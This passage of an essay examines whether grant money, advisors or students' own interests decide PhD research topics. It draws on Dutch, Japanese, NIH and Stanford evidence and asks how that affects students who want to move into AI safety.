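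PNN also found that changing supervisor was difficult. About 13% of candidates had considered it, but only 18% of those who wanted a new supervisor ended up with one. The reasons included bureaucracy and fear of harming their careers. In Groningen, scholarship students had no formal employment relationship with their supervisors, but an interviewee pointed out that the supervisor still decided whether they passed.

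The strongest objections to the experiment were about pay and rights. Scholarship students did largely the same work as employees for less money. Their scholarships did not rise with experience, and they had no holiday pay, year-end bonus or pension. They did not have to teach, which some of them liked, but more than half wanted to teach more, often to help their academic careers. Some said that their departments expected them to teach anyway, without pay.

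Scholarships may also have displaced jobs. Groningen hired fewer doctoral candidates as employees as its intake of scholarship students grew, although Lommertzen and colleagues could not show that one caused the other. In February 2022, PNN and Groningen's scholarship students petitioned for an immediate end to the experiment, arguing that it had brought inequality without the promised freedom.

That May, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, announced that he would not make the experiment permanent. According to Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Hoger Onderwijs-, Onderzoek- en Wetenschapsbeleid* (2022), he accepted that it had mostly met its goals but saw no convincing case for keeping it and thought that support for it was too fragile. DUB's *Minister Dijkgraaf draws a line under student PhDs* notes that Dutch universities had lobbied hard for student doctorates. Dijkgraaf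 refused to end the experiment immediately because the rules allowed that only if it was seriously harming research. It ended on August 31, 2024, and the universities had to employ any scholarship students who had not yet finished.

The trade was poor for most candidates, mainly because universities can let employees write their own proposals too. About one in six of Groningen's employed PhD candidates had already designed all or most of theirs. Lommertzen and colleagues suggest that universities could make better use of the freedom employees have. A professor with unrestricted money could do this by advertising a salaried post in AI safety and asking applicants which problem they would work on.

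### Moving to a safety problem from a job

Suppose the student who makes image classifiers faster has a four-year Dutch project post and decides after 18 months that she would rather study deception by language models. She has 30 months left. If she needs a year to learn the new subject, she has 18 months to produce a dissertation. On a 36-month contract, she would have six months. An American student who switched at the same point in a five-year doctorate would have 30 months.

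Her contract gives her more security than many American research assistants have. Once she passes the nine-month evaluation, the university normally has to keep paying her until the contract ends, even if her professor's interests change. She also has sick pay and a pension. But the contract doesn't protect her choice of topic, and the university can expect her to do the job it hired her for. To change projects, she needs her professor's agreement and, if a grant pays for the post, probably the sponsor's too.

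She may do better to resign and apply for a post on a safety problem. She would lose the 18 months, but she would get a full new contract and a supervisor who had chosen the subject. In Germany she would also have to stay within the six-year limit. After 18 months she would have four and a half years left, enough for another complete post, but after four years she would have only two. If she wanted to join an EU network, she would have to move to another country.

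An advertised safety post can be easier to use than a fellowship for an applicant who has not yet started a doctorate, because she doesn't have to persuade a computer vision professor to supervise her or come up with her own research plan. But she needs to read the project description carefully and ask who wrote it, when, and whether earlier candidates in the group have been able to change theirs.

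## Whether the money or the advisor decides the topic

Grants, contracts and job descriptions set written limits on a student's topic, but she might choose the same one without them. An opinion piece on the Node, a community site for biologists, complains that doctoral students are treated as "useful hands within someone else's grant". It also says a student's chance to explore depends on whether her advisor has the time, money and open-mindedness to support side projects. New funding would not help a student whose advisor lacks the time and open-mindedness.

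### The argument for lock-in

The argument that funding keeps machine learning students out of AI safety has four premises:

1. Most students get their pay from project money.
2. Project money fixes a student's topic.
3. Few projects concern AI safety.
4. Some students would choose a safety problem if they could.

If all four are true, some students who want to work on safety can't.

The first premise is weaker than it sounds, because universities pay for many research assistantships themselves. The federal government mainly funded about 23% of full-time doctoral students in computing in 2024, and other outside American sources supported about 7% in 2019. So perhaps three in ten students depend mainly on outside money at any one time, and some of them hold fellowships. More will depend on it at some point during their doctorates.

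The third premise is probably true, given how small NSF's safety program was, although nobody seems to have counted. But a project can have room for a safety problem without being about safety, as the grant for faster image classifiers showed.

Open Philanthropy turned down about 99% of the applicants for its AI fellowship in 2021, which is some evidence for the fourth premise too. Many of those rejected may have mainly wanted the money, but some probably cared about AI's long-term effects.

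It is hard to tell whether funding decides a student's topic. A student who is paid from a computer vision grant may work on computer vision because of the grant, because her advisor knows nothing else, or because she joined the group to study vision. Comparing her with a student on a fellowship doesn't settle the question, since students who win fellowships may have had more ideas of their own to begin with.

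### What advisors know and what they gain

*On the shoulders of students?* (Larivière, 2011) describes a 2008 survey in which Gemme and Gingras asked 104 graduate students in Quebec how they had arrived at their research projects. A supervisor had helped define the project for more than 92% of them. The share was 95.1% in applied sciences and engineering, 91.7% in the health sciences, 88.2% in the social sciences and humanities, and 85.7% in the pure sciences and mathematics.

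The Quebec supervisors helped choose the topic nearly as often in the social sciences and humanities as in engineering. If they got involved mainly because of project money, the difference should be much larger. In an American survey of more than 9,000 doctoral students, which Larivière also describes, 82% of engineering students had worked as research assistants, compared with 33% in the humanities. This suggests that most supervisors help choose the topic whoever pays. The evidence is weak, though, because a supervisor who hands over a finished plan and one who suggests a narrower question both count as having helped. With so few respondents in each field, the differences between fields could also reflect the answers of only a handful of people.

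Among the Quebec students, those in the sciences were more likely to choose a supervisor before a subject, while those in the social sciences and humanities usually chose the subject first. If machine learning is like the other sciences, a student who joins a computer vision professor's group has largely chosen computer vision, even if she has her own fellowship.

Professors have their own reasons to keep students' projects close to their research. Larivière cites a study by Kyvik and Smeby, who found that professors in the natural and medical sciences were more productive when they supervised students on projects related to their own work. They found no such difference in the social sciences and humanities.

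In *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, Shibayama (2019) studies this conflict of interest using data on how much autonomy 791 doctoral students had, and how widely they could explore, under 162 professors in Japanese life science laboratories. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term but better in the long term. The short-term loss hurts the professor, who needs results now, while the long-term gain goes mostly to the student, who has left by then. A professor therefore has a reason to withhold autonomy even when it would do the student more good than harm.

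Some professors can make up for the loss through the work their students contribute or the reputation that successful former students bring them. But Shibayama finds that this typically happens when students explore only a narrow range of questions, which makes their work less original. So a professor may let a student run her own project as long as it stays close to the laboratory's usual subject.

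An advisor can have a reason to refuse a change of topic even when the funding allows it. Suppose the second-year student would write two papers in the next two years if she stayed on image classifiers, but only one if she switched to deception by language models. Her advisor loses a paper even if her pay comes from an unrestricted gift. If her pay comes from a grant that is due for renewal, he also loses results he needs for the renewal proposal.

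The incentive may be weaker in American machine learning groups. Shibayama and Kobayashi (2017) explain in *Impact of Ph.D. training* that most Japanese doctoral programs last three years and follow a two-year master's degree. In science and engineering laboratories at national universities, one senior professor often oversees both the junior professors and the students, and barriers between laboratories can limit a student's contact with other groups. An American doctorate is longer, so the advisor has more time to benefit from what a student learns on a new topic. Many machine learning experiments also take days rather than months. But the field moves fast, and a year without papers can seem very long to an advisor who is up for tenure.

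Some evidence also comes from computing. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) sorts researchers into three groups by how independent they were of their advisors. During their doctorates, the most independent group wrote 49% of their papers with their advisors, compared with 61% in the middle group and 69% in the least independent.

| Group | Share of doctoral papers written with the advisor | Average papers during the doctorate |
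|---|---|---|
| Highly independent | 49% | 4.08 |
| Moderately independent | 61% | 3.45 |
| Weakly independent | 69% | 3.95 |

The most independent students published about as much as the least independent, so independence did not obviously reduce their output. This differs from Shibayama's finding in Japan. But a student who writes a paper without her advisor may not have chosen its topic, since she can write with her labmates on a question the advisor set.

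How much freedom an advisor gives students may also depend on how the advisor was trained. *Early career training and development of academic independence* (Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama, 2021) found that life scientists in Japan tended to train students in ways that reflected their own training. Scientists whose supervisors had encouraged them to leave conventional topics also tended to produce more original research later. Two students on identical grants could therefore have very different amounts of freedom if their advisors were trained differently.

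### Staying too long on the first topic

A student who stays on her first topic for too long may do less novel work later. Mattsson and Shibayama (2025), in *Shaping scientific careers*, surveyed 270 mid-career life scientists about how they had divided their time between topics as doctoral students and postdocs, and followed their research output for 15 years after the doctorate. The novelty of their later work rose with time spent on the first topic at first, as they learned their subject, then leveled off and fell. Those who had stayed too long produced less novel work even after they moved to other topics.

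The Institute for Future Initiatives' *A research paper from Prof. Sotaro Shibayama's group* reports that time students spent finding and framing a question was associated with more novelty, while time spent producing results was associated with less. Both associations lasted more than ten years after a change of topic. A research assistant who joins a project after her advisor has written the proposal may miss much of the work of finding and framing the question, which seems to help.

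These are associations, and caution may lead some people both to stay longer on one topic and to do less novel work. The scientists were also recalling how they had spent their time many years earlier. Still, the study gives students some reason to think that changing topics in the second or third year is not simply lost time.

### How much money it takes to move a professor

If project money decided topics, professors would change topics when a funder offered money for something new. Myers tested this in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) with data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH lets scientists propose almost any health research in its open competitions, but also sets money aside for calls on particular subjects. Myers used software to score how closely each call matched each scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied.

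Of about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call, only 0.055%, or roughly one in 1,800, led to an application. In one version of the analysis, the chance of an application rose by 0.175 percentage points when a call was one standard deviation more similar to the scientist's earlier work. (A standard deviation measures how far values typically fall from the average.) It rose by only 0.041 percentage points when a call offered one standard deviation more money. The effect of similarity was concentrated among the very closest matches. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that it was about 100 times as large in the top percentile of similarity as at the 80th percentile.

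Myers's main estimate is that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes about four times as much expected funding, which is the size of an award multiplied by the chance of winning it. A scientist with a 20% chance of winning a grant that pays $400,000 in its first year, close to the average in Myers's data, has expected funding of $80,000. To move her that far, NIH would have to raise her expected funding to $320,000, for instance with a 20% chance of $1.6 million or an 80% chance of the original $400,000. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price at an extra $1 million a year.

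One standard deviation is not a big change of subject. Myers gives the example of scientists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys. A project of average similarity, one standard deviation further away, would be testing a vaccine for SIV, the monkey relative of HIV. By Myers's estimate, the scientists would want four times the expected funding to choose SIV over dengue. Moving from image classifiers to deception by language models looks like a larger change.

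When the NIH announces money for a subject, it mostly attracts scientists who already work on related subjects. If machine learning is similar, students' topics match the grants that fund them largely because professors win grants for subjects they already know. The same explanation could partly account for Hottenrott and Lawson's finding that German research groups with more industry money took more ideas from large companies.

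Machine learning professors probably need less money than biomedical ones to change subjects. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, whereas a machine learning group can use the same processors and much of the same code for a new subject. The scientists Myers studied could also ignore a targeted call and apply to an open competition instead, but a professor who has just lost an NSF grant may be less selective.

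Students would probably also change subject for less money than professors would. A second-year student has no laboratory to refit and no reputation in her first subject to protect. Open Philanthropy's 2020 fellowships cost about $230,000 per student, which could cover several years of support. That might persuade a student to change subject, even though it would barely interest her advisor.

### Students who already like the topic

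Some students choose an advisor because they like the advisor's subject. If they would have worked on it anyway, the grant didn't decide their topic. In *Modeling when and how physics PhD students search for a research group* (2024), most of the students interviewed began by looking for departments with several professors in an area that interested them. But 12 did not mention looking at a department's research. Some chose mainly by location, and one applied to universities that waived the application fee.

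*2021 Stanford CS PhD Student Climate Survey Report* (2022) is the closest look at computing students. Kuditipudi, Shen and colleagues, who were doctoral students at Stanford, surveyed their own department in June 2021 and got 161 usable responses, from about half of its doctoral students. New students there "rotate", working with a different professor each quarter for most of the first year, and then "align" with one who agrees to advise them.

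About 70% of those who answered had joined the research area they predicted before they came, but 41% ended up with a different professor from the one they predicted. Most of these students evidently arrive with an area in mind and stay in it, which supports the idea that students choose their own subjects. However, an area such as language processing is broad, and a student can get the area she wanted and still find that no professor in it will let her study deception.

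Kuditipudi and colleagues also asked students why they had not aligned with a professor they had hoped to work with. Students could give more than one reason, and 69 gave at least one.

| Reason | Students | Share of the 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed research interest | 35 | 51% |
| Not a personality fit | 34 | 49% |
| Advisor's funding or time | 26 | 38% |
| Other | 7 | 10% |

Money was not the most common reason, even though the same answer also covered time. These answers may not be reliable, because students often can't tell whether money is the real obstacle. Verostek and colleagues point out that a student has to take a professor's word that there is no funding, so the professor can turn the student away without much explanation. Some of the 26 may have been turned away by a professor who preferred another student.

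Competition for places can also narrow a student's choices. Of the 40 students in the survey who did exactly three rotations in 2020–21, eight received no offer from any professor, and seven of those were in AI or machine learning. One student wrote that high demand for AI professors made rotations feel like a long interview, and that people might do all their rotations in the area they knew best to be sure of getting a place. Such a student gives up on a new subject before any sponsor or advisor has asked her to. Money may still play a part, since it limits how many students a professor can take.

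The survey covered one rich department in a pandemic year, before ChatGPT, and did not ask about AI safety. It also took students' interests as given. Many of the physics students had found their interests through undergraduate research, where someone else usually chooses the project. If a professor's grant paid for that project, the grant may have influenced an interest the student later felt was her own choice.

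### Whether fellows were different from the start

Funders choose fellows partly for their ideas and past research, so fellows might pursue more unusual topics even if the money had no effect. The comparison of NSF fellows with applicants who received honorable mentions reduces this problem, but it did not measure topics.

Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), in *Training the scientific workforce*, studied biomedical doctorates after an NIH task force recommended fewer research assistantships and more fellowships and traineeships. They used instrumental variables, which rely on a factor that changes the type of funding but is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. Programs that received more NIH fellowships and traineeships enrolled more students, especially women. But research assistants, as noted earlier, more often went into research jobs, and *Illuminating systematic differences in no job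 offers for STEM doctoral recipients* puts their lead over fellows at 4.6 to 11 percentage points.

This would be surprising if fellows were just stronger students, although strong students may also have better offers outside research. A likely reason is that advisors give closer attention to students whose results they need. The source of a student's pay can therefore change how her advisor treats her. For a student who wants to move into AI safety, that could mean more freedom but less help.

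### What the evidence supports

Project money limits the choice of topic, since a federal grant can pay a student only for work on its own project. Within that limit, the advisor seems to matter more. Advisors usually help define the project, have their own reasons to keep it close to their work, and probably won the grant for a subject they already knew. The Belgian doctoral candidates described earlier, some of whom held personal awards, also had more control over how they did their research than over its topic.

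The second premise therefore holds for a student who has a willing and able advisor and lacks only the money. A fellowship would help such a student most. It would do much less for a student whose advisor knows only computer vision, unless she also found another supervisor.

No study seems to have followed machine learning students' topics and compared them by type of funding, though it should be possible. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* covers nearly all American doctoral graduates in science and engineering since 1950, and comes with public datasets that report graduates by technology area, including AI, and by source of support. These categories are too broad to separate a dissertation on deception from one on faster classifiers, so a researcher would also need the text of the dissertations and of the grants that paid for them.

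The most useful cases would be students whose money or advisor changed partway through. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| What changes | If the money decides | If the advisor decides | If the student's interest decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research assistant wins a fellowship and keeps her advisor | She often leaves the grant's topic | She stays in the advisor's field | She carries on as before |
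| Her grant ends, and the advisor's new money is for another subject | She changes topic | She changes only if the advisor wants her to | She looks for other money to continue |
| Her advisor leaves, and she keeps her funding | She stays on the topic | She moves toward the new advisor's field | She looks for an advisor who knows her topic |

Comparing each student's work before and after the change, rather than comparing different students, would also help with the problem that stronger students win fellowships. The 2025 terminations of NSF grants may have created many cases of the second kind. Most of the affected students have not graduated, so their dissertations will not be available for some time.
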